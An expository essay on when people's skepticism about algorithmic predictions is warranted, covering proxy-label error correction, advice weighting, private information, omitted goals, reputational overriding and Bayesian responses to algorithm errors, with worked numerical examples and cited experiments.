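Many tools predict whether something will happen, and here skepticism about the label often means changing the probability. Let p be the model's probability that the proxy label is positive, and q the probability that the target is. The proxy has a false-positive rate a, the chance that it is positive when the target is negative, and a false-negative rate b, the chance that it is negative when the target is positive. A positive label can come from a true positive that the records caught or a true negative that they got wrong, so

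p = (1 − b)q + a(1 − q)

Solving for q gives

q = (p − a) / (1 − a − b)

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the formula for error rates that can vary from case to case. The formula requires a + b to be less than 1. If a + b equals 1, the label is equally likely to be positive whatever the truth is, and p contains no information about q.

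Suppose a child welfare tool gives a 30 percent chance of a recorded problem. The records wrongly show a problem for 5 percent of safe children and miss 40 percent of children in danger. Then q, the chance that the child is in danger, is 0.25/0.55, or about 45 percent. A screener who distrusts these records has good reason to be more worried than the tool's 30 percent prediction would justify.

With these error rates, the correction raises any probability above 11 percent and lowers any below it, because false positives make up most of the recorded problems among low-risk families. The correction also changes the threshold for investigating. If it is worth investigating whenever the chance of danger is above 20 percent, as in the earlier caseworker example, the screener should investigate whenever the tool's figure is above 16 percent, rather than 20.

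Real proxies can have much larger error rates. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the data behind the health-cost algorithm and estimated that cost as a proxy for medical need had a false-positive rate of 0.37 and a false-negative rate of 0.38. That makes 1 − a − b only 0.25, so the correction multiplies differences between predictions by four, turning probabilities of 45 and 55 percent into 32 and 72 percent. It also multiplies any error in the model's probability by four, so a doctor should be less confident in the corrected figure.

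Among patients enrolled in the care program, the estimated error rates were 0.64 and 0.13. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues suggest that closer supervision raised these patients' costs beyond what their illness would explain. For an enrolled patient with a predicted probability of 70 percent, the enrolled rates give a 26 percent chance of high need. The rates for the whole population would give 132 percent, which is impossible, so they clearly don't apply. Even the enrolled rates may not fit every enrolled patient. The method assumes that error rates are the same for everyone with the same enrollment status, and the racial gap in spending that Obermeyer and colleagues found makes that doubtful.

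Epidemiologists apply the same correction to disease surveys. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3 percent, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The test's error rates came from a separate study that compared it with a laboratory test. After correction, the estimated prevalence was 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The separate study included only 32 uninfected women, one of whom had a false positive. The corrected figure would have been nearly 6 percent if none of them had, and negative if two had. So even a user with measured error rates may not know them precisely enough to make a useful correction.

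### What a user could know

A model's developers can measure A on held-back cases, and an agency could pass the figure on to its staff. The nurse could also compare her own past estimates with the billing records. This would give her H + M, which is 200 in the example, rather than H alone, because the records contain the mismatch.

Comparing her estimates with the model's gives her no new information, because the average squared gap between them is H + A + M, the sum of the two figures she already has. So she can't work out from the billing records how much of the 200 is her own error and how much is the proxy's. The best weight on the model is 0.89 if the error is all hers, and 0 if it is all the proxy's, since her own estimates would then be perfect. Two nurses who differ in how much they trust their own estimates could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same records without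 either making an arithmetic mistake.

Separating H from M requires evidence about Y\* that doesn't come from the proxy. The agency could have specialists assess what a sample of patients actually need. A cheaper option is to have two equally skilled nurses estimate the same patients' needs separately. If their errors are independent, the average squared difference between their estimates is 2H, and subtracting H from the 200 leaves M. But mistakes that both nurses make cancel out of the difference, so the agency would underestimate H, overestimate M, and conclude that its nurses should discount the model more than is warranted.

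Without such evidence, the nurse can still use her best guess about M. If she must choose one weight for all her patients, only the expected value of M matters for squared error. A nurse who thinks M is equally likely to be 0 or 200 should therefore choose 0.44, the same weight as a nurse who is sure it is 100.

She can also ask how large M would have to be to change what she does. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis when a proxy's relation to the target can't be checked. With H = 100 and A = 25, the model deserves more weight than the nurse as long as M is below 75, which means that billed hours typically differ from needed hours by less than about 9. She may be able to judge that from experience even if she couldn't put a number on M. Conversely, a nurse who gives the model a weight of 0.2 is acting as if M were 375, a typical mismatch of about 19 hours.

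If she has no idea, giving the two estimates equal weight is a reasonable default. In the example, equal weights beat the nurse's estimate alone unless M is above 275, and beat the model alone unless M is below about 8. At M = 100, they give an expected error of 56.25, barely worse than the 55.6 at the best weight. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages have been hard to beat across decades of forecasting research, and often do better than sophisticated weights that should in theory be better. This is partly because forecasters have to estimate those weights from limited data, and mistakes in the estimates add error to the combined forecast. Averages do less well when one of the forecasts is poor, and they gain little when the forecasts use much the same information.

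When people must either accept or reject a prediction, they can't average it with their own judgment, but relative accuracy still matters. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of ways to combine human and AI judgments, people who are as accurate as an AI do best when they don't generally lean toward accepting or rejecting its advice. People do better leaning toward acceptance when the AI is much more accurate than they are, and toward rejection when it is less accurate. They also do better if they can tell which pieces of advice are correct. For a tool with a flawed proxy, the relevant accuracy is accuracy about Y\*.

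### People underweight most advice

The formula also applies to advice from people. If the adviser is estimating the same thing as the person being advised and is equally accurate, then M = 0 and A = H, and the best weight is 0.5. Yaniv tested this with 30 students who estimated the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. For each question, they then saw an estimate drawn at random from those other people had given in an earlier study, and could revise their own. They earned a bonus for accuracy. Their average weight on advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5.

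If the students and their advisers were equally accurate and their errors were independent, giving the advice a constant weight of 0.27 would cut expected squared error by 39 percent, while equal weights would cut it by 50 percent. The students would therefore have got most of the available benefit while still underusing the advice.

Psychologists call this tendency egocentric discounting, and it also appears in tasks other than history questions. The review *Social information use and social information waste* covers five kinds of experimental task and counts 45 studies in which participants clearly gave too little weight to information from others, plus 4 ambiguous ones. People also discount statistical advice. Yaniv cites a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people gave their own forecasts more weight than statistical ones when combining the two.

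Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. Users of a model that displays only a score are in the same position. But not knowing the reasons for an estimate isn't evidence that they are bad, so Yaniv's explanation doesn't make the discounting warranted.

Two of Yaniv's other findings make more sense given the formula. Students who knew more gave less weight to advice, as they should if their H was smaller. Students also gave less weight to advice further from their own estimate. With fixed variances, the formula gives advice the same weight at any distance, but a person who is unsure how reliable the advice is can learn about its reliability from the gap. For example, the nurse who thinks that M is equally likely to be 0 or 200 should adjust the weight to the gap if all the errors are normally distributed.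 If the model's estimate is 5 hours from hers, a small M becomes more likely and the best weight is 0.60. If it is 40 hours away, a large M becomes much more likely and the best weight is 0.32.

This argument works for the nurse because she knows her own H. Someone unsure of their own accuracy should also take a large gap as a sign that the error may be theirs. The review raises a similar objection to the idea that disagreement is evidence against an adviser. The idea doesn't explain why people would think themselves more reliable than a random stranger on a topic neither knows much about.

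Equal weighting is also the wrong standard for many experiments. *Context of advice*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, points out that it is correct only when the advice is as reliable as the person's first estimate. Any weight above zero was too much when Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave people advice from a random number generator in 2017, while a weight of 0.5 may be too little for an expert's advice. Another chapter of the thesis, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, accepts that participants would earn more in these experiments if they relied more on advice, but argues that excessive trust can have very serious consequences outside the laboratory. That risk may explain why people habitually discount advice, but it justifies doing so in a particular case only if the person has some reason to think that the adviser might be careless or dishonest.

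Recent experiments with AI advice have found higher average weights, though the figures depend on how researchers calculate them. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), people choosing a pension portfolio gave an AI's recommendation an average weight of 0.41. But 77 people, about a fifth of the sample, didn't revise their choice, and the rest averaged 0.51. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment with 69 participants. Fitting a single weight to all their forecasts gave 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert, with wide margins of error. Calculating a weight for each forecast, leaving out small gaps between the initial forecast and the advice and limiting the results to between 0 and 1, gave 0.41 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert.

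When people underweight advice in general, a low weight on a model is hard to interpret. Yaniv's students gave advice about 54 percent of the weight it would deserve if the advisers were as accurate as the students. Suppose a nurse treats all advice that way and has never thought about whether billed hours match needed hours. If the proxy were perfect, the model would deserve a weight of 0.80, so she gives it 54 percent of that, or 0.43. A nurse who knows that M is 100 and weights the model optimally gives it 0.44.

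## Private information, other goals and reputation as reasons to override

The nurse who estimates home care gives the model the same weight for every patient, but people who override a prediction usually have a reason specific to the case. They may have information the model lacks, care about something it doesn't predict, or be thinking about how the decision will make them look. Any of these reasons can lead a sensible person to stray far from an accurate prediction, and the resulting records can look much like algorithm aversion.

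### The broken leg

Meehl, whose 1954 book made the case for statistical prediction, also supplied the best-known argument for overriding it. Suppose an equation uses a professor's age, field and personality to predict a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the equation. The broken leg is private information, meaning a relevant fact that the person knows but the model doesn't include, and such accidents are too rare in past cases for the model to account for them.

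Bayes' rule shows how strong the fact has to be. A 90 percent forecast means odds of 9 to 1 that the professor will go. If a newly broken leg is 100 times as common among people who stay home as among people who go out, learning that he has one changes the odds to 100 to 9 that he will stay home, a probability of about 92 percent. If he only looked tired at lunch, and this is twice as common among people who stay home, the odds are still 9 to 2 that he will go, or about 82 percent. The model lacks both facts, and both are reasons to lower the forecast, but only the broken leg is a reason to predict that he will stay home.

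In their 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that an unusual fact, such as a broken leg, can justify overriding a statistical rule. But they argued that clinicians who are free to override the rule find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

A clinician can lower her accuracy by overriding a model even if some of her exceptions are excellent. Suppose she reviews 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and finds 20 broken legs, all cases where the model is wrong. She also overrides 100 other predictions because of facts that turn out not to matter, and the model is right about 80 of those. She gains 20 correct answers from the broken legs, but in the other 100 cases she turns 80 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, a net loss of 60. Overall she has 40 fewer correct answers than the model alone. She would have broken even with about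 33 false exceptions instead of 100.

Finding out which side is right in a particular hospital or agency requires knowing how often the model was wrong in the cases people overrode. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the overrides helped if the model was wrong in more than half of those cases. This check works only if the outcome can be observed whichever decision the person made, and if it is the outcome people care about.

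An average over all overrides could hide useful ones among the bad. The agency could ask staff to record the fact behind each override before anyone knows the outcome, then compare how often overrides are right for each kind of fact. It might find that staff are usually right when they override because a relative has moved out, but not when they do so because a parent sounded sincere. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes a more general measure, the information gain, which is how much a signal adds to the information already in the AI's predictions or the person's decisions. If a parent's apparent sincerity doesn't improve predictions among families with the same score, it gives staff no reason to think the score is wrong.

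If a screener overrides the tool because she has real private information, her overrides should predict outcomes. Among families with the same high score, the ones whose cases she closes should turn out safer than the ones she investigates. If she overrides it arbitrarily because she dislikes it, the two groups should turn out about equally safe. Researchers have looked for this kind of expertise in field data, including among the college advisers in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025). But the groups may also differ very little if a screener makes a few good overrides and many bad ones. Her records would then resemble those of someone averse to algorithms, although her problem is that she can't tell which facts matter.

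### Using the same weight everywhere

Even people who have useful private information may combine it badly with an algorithm's prediction. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a habit they call naive advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and give the algorithm's about the same weight whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

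In a made-up example, an algorithm forecasts a shop's weekly sales from past sales and prices. Its forecast is exactly right except that its data don't include a local festival, which will add 40 sales. The manager knows about the festival, but her own forecasts are otherwise 20 too high.

| | Algorithm | Manager alone | Constant weight of 0.5 | Algorithm plus festival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 100 | 120 | 110 | 100 |
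| Festival week | 100 | 160 | 130 | 140 |

With a constant weight, the manager is 10 too high in the ordinary week and 10 too low in the festival week. She goes wrong by averaging two whole forecasts, which brings in her own error every week and counts only half of the festival's effect. She should start from the algorithm's figure and add 40 when there is a festival. Her weight on advice would then be 1 in the ordinary week and 0.33 in the festival week.

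Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested whether people give an algorithm's predictions a constant weight. Participants in their online experiment predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended toward a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't.

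In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This reduced prediction error by 25 percent. In a third, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced error by 34 percent. A list of features would have been of little use to people who rejected algorithms on principle, so the improvements suggest that much of the original error came from not knowing how to combine the algorithm's prediction with private information.

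The sign of naive advice weighting is that the weight on the algorithm stays the same when the amount of private information changes. An experimenter who studied only ordinary weeks would see the manager underuse an excellent algorithm and might call her averse. In festival weeks, she would seem to trust it too much. Her average weight over both kinds of week is 0.5, below the ideal average of 0.67, so the average also looks like mild aversion and doesn't show that she overweights the algorithm in festival weeks.

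People can also mistake shared information for private information. A radiologist who sees a shadow on an X-ray may treat it as a reason to override an AI's prediction, although the AI has analyzed the same image. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found in an experiment that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between the two. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of decision. In the model, the benefit of AI assistance depends partly on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows.

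Overconfident people can give an algorithm's advice too little weight without distrusting algorithms. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) studied people checking facts with AI predictions and found that they responded too little when the AI was confident, more because they overestimated the precision of their own information than because they underestimated the AI. Such people would probably also give too little weight to advice from a well-informed colleague. An experiment that measures only how much weight they give the algorithm's advice couldn't distinguish them from people who distrust algorithms.

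### House prices with missing information

House prices make a convenient test because researchers know the real price and can choose what to hide from the model. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) asked 664 people in the United States to predict sale prices in Ames, Iowa, without telling them where the houses were. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a prediction from a model trained without three of those facts: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the house's materials and finish. The model's accuracy was 69.77 percent, compared with 80.63 percent for a model that used all eight.

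Some of the missing facts were more useful than others. Adding the materials rating to the model improved its accuracy by 6.23 percent, while adding the type of heating improved it by only 0.80 percent. Heating predicts prices well by itself, but facts the model already had, such as the age of the house, can provide much of the same information. A participant who adjusted heavily for heating would have been correcting for an omission that had little effect on the model's accuracy.

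Each participant practiced on 12 houses, learning the real price after each one, and then predicted prices for 12 more without feedback. The researchers chose houses so that the three missing facts would raise the model's prediction for half of them and lower it for the other half, so that a rule such as "always go higher than the model" wouldn't work. One group received no prompt about the missing facts, another received one at the start, and a third also saw a reminder with every house.

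Participants used their private information well. Their predictions were on average $17,841 closer to the sale price than the model's. The advantage was $17,466 with no prompt, $15,560 with the initial prompt and $20,226 with constant reminders, but neither prompted group was significantly more accurate than the group without prompts. Most people had noticed the useful facts anyway. In written comments, 80 percent mentioned using at least one of the three facts, including people who had not been told that the model lacked them.

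The initial prompt increased error among people with less experience of browsing houses. They apparently adjusted the model's prediction because they knew it lacked something, but didn't know how much to adjust. Constant reminders seemed to prevent this. Among more experienced participants, a combination of the model's prediction and the three facts it lacked explained people's predictions much better when they received reminders. This suggests that without reminders, these participants relied more on their own reading of all eight facts.

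Some comments show how people with a good reason to discount a prediction can discount it too much. One experienced participant wrote that the model had been no help, "especially since they were missing information." The model did lack some facts, but it still used the other five. Another participant started from the model's prediction, assumed it reflected average values for the missing facts, and adjusted the price up or down. Both could cite the same missing facts, so citing them doesn't show whether a person discounted the prediction by the right amount.

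In another experiment, some participants saw photographs that the model did not have. The experiment used 15 houses taken from real estate listings, and the model predicted each price from the house's street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Of the 101 participants in the analysis, 53 saw only those facts and 48 also saw a photograph of the house. Everyone estimated the price, saw the model's estimate, and then gave a final answer. The table shows the average error.

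| | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with model | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Working alone, people who saw photographs were still less accurate than the model, but they improved on its accuracy when they worked with it. A person's lower overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that their overrides do harm. Without photographs, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

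If participants with photographs had always chosen the closer of their own first estimate and the model's, they would have reduced the model's average error by $61,970. They achieved $27,860 of this reduction, or 45 percent, compared with 34 percent for people without photographs. Their other changes to the model's estimates added $12,789 to the average error, leaving a net reduction of $15,071. Nobody could be expected to achieve the full reduction, because people don't know in advance which estimate is closer. The rational benchmark is therefore lower, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

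The person also needs to know what the model can add. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tested explanations of an AI's house-price predictions. When the AI had plenty of information that complemented the person's own, its predictions reduced average error by 5.96 percentage points without an explanation and by 5.88 points with a standard explanation of how each feature affected the prediction. Adding an explanation that highlighted the complementary information increased the reduction to 6.94 points.

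In all these experiments the researchers knew what information the model lacked, but researchers who work from ordinary records may not. If the listings database had no photographs, a buyer who offered $50,000 less than the model's price because the roof was falling in would look the same as a buyer who had ignored the model.

### Goals the prediction leaves out

A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial cares about whether he will come to court, and also about his liberty, job and children. A model that predicts missed court dates covers only the first of these. The others are omitted payoffs, consequences that matter to the decision-maker but aren't part of the predicted outcome. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, warn that ignoring such payoffs can make a judge's decisions look worse than they are.

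Better predictions can't remove the problem. Suppose a perfect model predicts that a man charged with shoplifting will miss his hearing if the judge releases him. Jailing him would prevent that, but he would lose three weeks of liberty and perhaps his job. A judge who thinks the missed hearing is the smaller harm should release him, even though she fully believes the prediction. The training label is also sound, because it correctly records whether defendants missed their hearings.

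When the forecast is uncertain, these other goals affect how high the risk must be to justify detention. Suppose a judge considers a missed hearing twice as bad as detention. If the chance of a missed hearing is p, releasing the defendant has an expected loss of 2p. Detaining him has a loss of 1 whether or not he would have come to court, so she should detain him only if p is above 0.5. A colleague who considers a missed hearing four times as bad as detention should detain him if p is above 0.25. The two judges will disagree about a defendant with a 40 percent chance of missing court, even though both fully accept the forecast.

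If the court's software recommends detention above 0.25, the first judge will override it for everyone between 0.25 and 0.5. Her overrides all favor release and stop at a particular risk level, which would be odd for someone who ignored the score. The pattern is harder to see if she also considers individual circumstances, for example by releasing single parents at higher risk levels. If parenthood doesn't affect court attendance, the defendants she releases at a given score will be as likely to miss court as the ones she jails. Her overrides then contain no information about the predicted outcome, just like arbitrary overrides by someone averse to algorithms.

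Asking the judge for a probability as well as a decision would help show why she overrode the algorithm. If she agrees with its forecast of 40 percent but releases the defendant, she has accepted the forecast and disagreed about what to do with it. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) notes that it can be difficult to separate a decision-maker's biases from their private information when only decisions are observed, although experimental data may make this possible.

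Other goals can also affect answers to questions meant to be only about prediction. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis via Crowdsourcing Studies*, asked laypeople to predict whether offenders would be re-arrested. Participants often predicted re-arrest even when they put its likelihood well below 50 percent. Someone who thinks re-arrest is 35 percent likely and answers "yes" may believe that failing to predict a re-arrest is worse than wrongly predicting one. If a tool also gives 35 percent and the experimenter counts that as a "no", the participant seems to have rejected a prediction that exactly matches their own. The researchers also found that real judicial decisions depended partly on factors unrelated to the likelihood of re-arrest, while the laypeople's predictions did not.

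The tool may change how much people care about risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) ran an experiment in which 2,140 laypeople made simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans. In the pretrial setting, seeing a risk assessment made people's decisions more sensitive to increases in the risk they perceived, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. In the loan setting, it made people more averse to risk and reduced government aid by 8.3 percent.

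Green and Chen's results complicate a natural way of measuring people's goals, which is to observe how they trade risk against liberty without a tool and assume they want the same trade-off with one. A participant who followed the risk assessment closely might have become more accurate about risk but given liberty less weight than they would on reflection, so high reliance wouldn't show that they had made a better decision.

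### Overriding to look skilled

A worker may also override an algorithm because of what following it would suggest about their skill. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, a theoretical paper by Gregory Weitzner, models a worker who forecasts a yes-or-no outcome for a manager. Half of workers are high-skill and more accurate than the algorithm, and the other half are low-skill and less accurate. Workers know their own type, but the manager doesn't. She sees both forecasts and the outcome, then updates her belief about the worker's skill. The worker wants that belief to be as favorable as possible.

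The manager would like high-skill workers to report their own view and low-skill workers to repeat the algorithm's. But that arrangement can't last, because everyone would want to override the algorithm to look high-skill. Suppose high-skill workers are right 85 percent of the time, the algorithm 70 percent and low-skill workers 55 percent. If only high-skill workers overrode the algorithm, the manager would know that anyone who did so was high-skill, even if their forecast turned out wrong. If a worker followed the algorithm and was right, the manager would be only 46 percent confident that the worker was high-skill.

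As more low-skill workers override, an override becomes weaker evidence of skill, and being wrong damages a worker's reputation more. In equilibrium, a low-skill worker who disagrees with the algorithm expects the same reputation from following it as from overriding it. With these numbers, low-skill workers override the algorithm in about 74 percent of disagreements. Average accuracy is about 72 percent, compared with 77.5 percent if low-skill workers always followed the algorithm.

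The workers in Weitzner's own example differ less in accuracy. High-skill workers are right 62 percent of the time, the algorithm 60 percent and low-skill workers 55 percent. Low-skill workers then follow the algorithm in only about 1.5 percent of disagreements. Average accuracy is 58.5 percent, below the algorithm's and almost exactly what the workers would achieve without it.

The low-skill worker's overrides serve his own interests but give his employer worse forecasts, so whether they are rational depends on whose payoff the benchmark uses. Either way, they aren't warranted skepticism, because his evidence about the forecast gives him no reason to reject it. A judge who releases a defendant out of concern for his liberty differs from the worker because weighing liberty is part of the job the public has given her.

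Reputational overriding looks much like aversion in the data, because in both cases less accurate people reject a more accurate algorithm, and their forecasts can end up worse than the algorithm's alone. Low-skill workers also override more often when the algorithm is less accurate, as they would if they were only judging its quality. Changing the incentives should separate reputational overriding from aversion. In Weitzner's model, the overrides stop if the manager can't see the algorithm's forecast, or if the worker has a long-term wage that doesn't depend on performance. Someone who dislikes algorithms would have no reason to stop overriding in either case. The model also applies to any forecast that both the worker and manager can see, so the worker should be just as reluctant to repeat a human consultant's forecast.

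Either change would be easier to make in an experiment than in a firm. The people who maintain the algorithm need to see its forecasts, and a manager who promises not to look at them may be tempted to look anyway. Guaranteed wages could attract low-skill applicants. Asking workers to forecast before they see the algorithm's forecasts removes the reason to override them, but also prevents workers from using them.

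There is little direct evidence that workers behave this way. Weitzner cites a 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients rated doctors lower if they used computerized recommendations. This supports the assumption that following an algorithm can hurt someone's reputation, but the patients weren't the doctors' employers, and the study doesn't show that doctors override advice to avoid low ratings. The mechanism should matter less when workers make many decisions with quick feedback, since the manager soon learns who is good. It can't explain why people discount algorithms in anonymous experiments where nobody is judging their skill.

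Fear of blame is a related reason to override, and there is some evidence about when it would be justified. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

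A doctor worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept standard recommendations, but less reason than she might think to reject unusual ones. If she rejects them anyway, her overrides should cluster where the AI departs from normal practice, however accurate it is there. A doctor who believes the AI is unreliable for unusual treatments would produce the same pattern. Researchers could distinguish the two doctors by asking each which treatment she expects to work better, or by telling each that nobody can hold her liable and seeing whether her choices change.

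## Losing confidence after seeing an algorithm err

Doctors, screeners and judges may also discount an algorithm because they have watched it make mistakes. Mistakes are evidence about accuracy, so some loss of confidence is warranted. In the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion, people seemed to lose too much confidence. After watching a model make forecasts, many bet on a less accurate human.

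### Betting on the model or the person

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with two forecasting tasks. In one task, participants played a business school admissions officer and used eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, to predict the applicant's percentile for success among their classmates. The researchers defined success as an equal mix of grades, respect from fellow students, prestige of the first employer and job success two years after graduation. In the other task, participants ranked U.S. states from 1 to 50 by the number of airline passengers departing in 2011, using five facts such as the state's population rank and its number of major airports.

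For each task, the researchers built a statistical model that used the same facts participants were given. Participants therefore had no information about a case that the model lacked, and their bonuses depended on the outcome it predicted. This gave them little reason to discount the model on the grounds that they had private information or cared about a different outcome.

In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first stage had 15 forecasts about students or 10 about states. One group made forecasts and then saw the true outcomes, another saw the model's forecasts and the true outcomes, and a third did both. The control group skipped the stage. Everyone then made a single choice about whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus in the next stage.

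| Study | Participants | Bonus forecasts | Alternative to the model | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | 10 students | Own forecasts | $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles |
| 2 | 206, who all saw both sets of forecasts | 10 students | Own forecasts | $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles, $1 for each within 20, or up to $10 based on average error |
| 3a | 410 | 1 state | Own forecasts | $1 for the exact rank, less $0.15 for each rank of error |
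| 3b | 1,036 | 1 state | Own forecasts | Same as Study 3a |
| 4 | 354 | 10 students | Another participant's forecasts | Same as Study 1 |

The model was more accurate in every study. People's average error was 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's for students and 90 to 97 percent larger for states. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 and the participants' own forecasts $1.38.

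Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. The reported test statistics imply that people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts chose the model less often than people who had not seen the model perform, by about 40 percentage points in Study 1, 13 in Study 3a, 15 in Study 3b and 23 in Study 4. Seeing the human's results did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the human.

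Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The table gives the averages for Study 1 and for Study 3b, the largest of the five.

| Forecasts seen in the first stage | Model, Study 1 | Self, Study 1 | Model, Study 3b | Self, Study 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Own | 3.17 | 2.47 | 3.61 | 2.78 |
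| Model's | 2.49 | 2.60 | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 | 3.36 | 2.90 |

In all four studies that varied what people saw, seeing the model perform significantly lowered their confidence in it, but seeing the human perform significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

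Self-confidence also affected whether people chose the model. In Study 2, people who could earn a bonus for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the actual result were less likely to choose the model than people with stricter bonus rules. The easier target made them more confident in themselves but no less confident in the model.

### Confidence that started too high

Whether participants lost too much confidence depends on what they believed beforehand. In Study 1, people who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would predict within 5 percentiles of the true result 47 percent of the time. Those who had watched only the model guessed 28 percent. Judging by the bonuses, the true figure was about 18 percent, so watching the model made participants' estimates more accurate, though still too high.

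Participants also overestimated their own accuracy. Those who had seen no forecasts guessed that their own would fall within 5 percentiles of the correct answer 37 percent of the time, and those who had seen only their own results guessed 27 percent. The true figure was about 14 percent.

In Study 3b, people's expectations fell by about half for whichever forecaster they had watched. Watching the model's forecasts lowered the number of states people expected it to rank perfectly from 30.4 to 15.2 out of 50. Seeing their own results lowered the number they expected to rank perfectly themselves from 16.7 to 8.4. The true figures were 6.0 for the model and 2.2 for people. The confidence ratings show a clearer asymmetry, but the scale has no correct answer, so it is hard to say how far a rating should fall from 3.75.

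Participants' bets in Study 3b are harder to justify than their beliefs. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts expected the model to be off by 6.5 ranks on average and themselves by 8.3, yet they were less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it perform. Participants gave these estimates after placing their bets, so if some adjusted them to justify betting on themselves, their beliefs beforehand would have favored the model even more.

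The way people break ties may explain part of this. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Someone who expects the same bonus either way loses nothing by choosing the human. Participants had to bet entirely on one or the other, so a modest fall in confidence in the model could change many bets if it left people equally confident in both.

Some participants in Study 1 saw evidence that favored their own forecasts over the model's. The model's forecasts were within 5 percentiles of the correct answer 18 percent of the time and participants' were 14 percent of the time, so in 15 forecasts the model would be expected to have 2.7 hits and the participant 2.1. If hits were independent, the participant would have at least as many as the model about 48 percent of the time. Participants could also compare the sizes of the errors, which are more informative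 than hits. Of the 90 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 61 saw the model do better on average error, and the other 29 had a real reason to bet on themselves.

This explanation is much weaker for the airline studies, because about 91 percent of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues found that even participants who had seen the model do better were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. The difference was significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4, but not in Study 3a.

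### How much one error should change

A Bayesian learner starts with a belief about an algorithm's accuracy and revises it after each prediction. Beta(*a*, *b*) can represent this belief as a record of *a* correct predictions and *b* wrong ones, real or imagined, with an expected accuracy of *a* / (*a* + *b*). Each new prediction adds one to *a* or *b*.

Suppose a manager's belief about a new model's accuracy is Beta(19, 1), and her belief about a longtime colleague's accuracy is Beta(70, 30). The model and the colleague then each make one mistake.

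| | Before | After one error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 19/20 = 0.950 | 19/21 = 0.905 | −0.045 |
| Colleague | 70/100 = 0.700 | 70/101 = 0.693 | −0.007 |

She loses more than six times as much confidence in the model as in the colleague, even though she has no bias against algorithms. If a forecaster has an expected accuracy of *m* based on *n* predictions, an error lowers it by *m* / (*n* + 1). Her confidence in the model falls further partly because she expected more of it, but mostly because its record is shorter. If the colleague's record also had only 20 predictions, an error would lower his expected accuracy by 0.033.

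Losing confidence faster therefore doesn't by itself show algorithm aversion. The manager should still use the model, which she expects to be right about 90 percent of the time. If she saw no more of her colleague's predictions, the model would have to make eight errors in a row before she expected it to be less accurate than him.

A smaller initial advantage can disappear after one error. If her belief about the model were Beta(3, 1), the error would lower the accuracy she expects from 0.75 to 0.60. Switching to the colleague would then be reasonable. An experimenter who saw only the switch could not tell whether she was overreacting or had never been very sure about the model.

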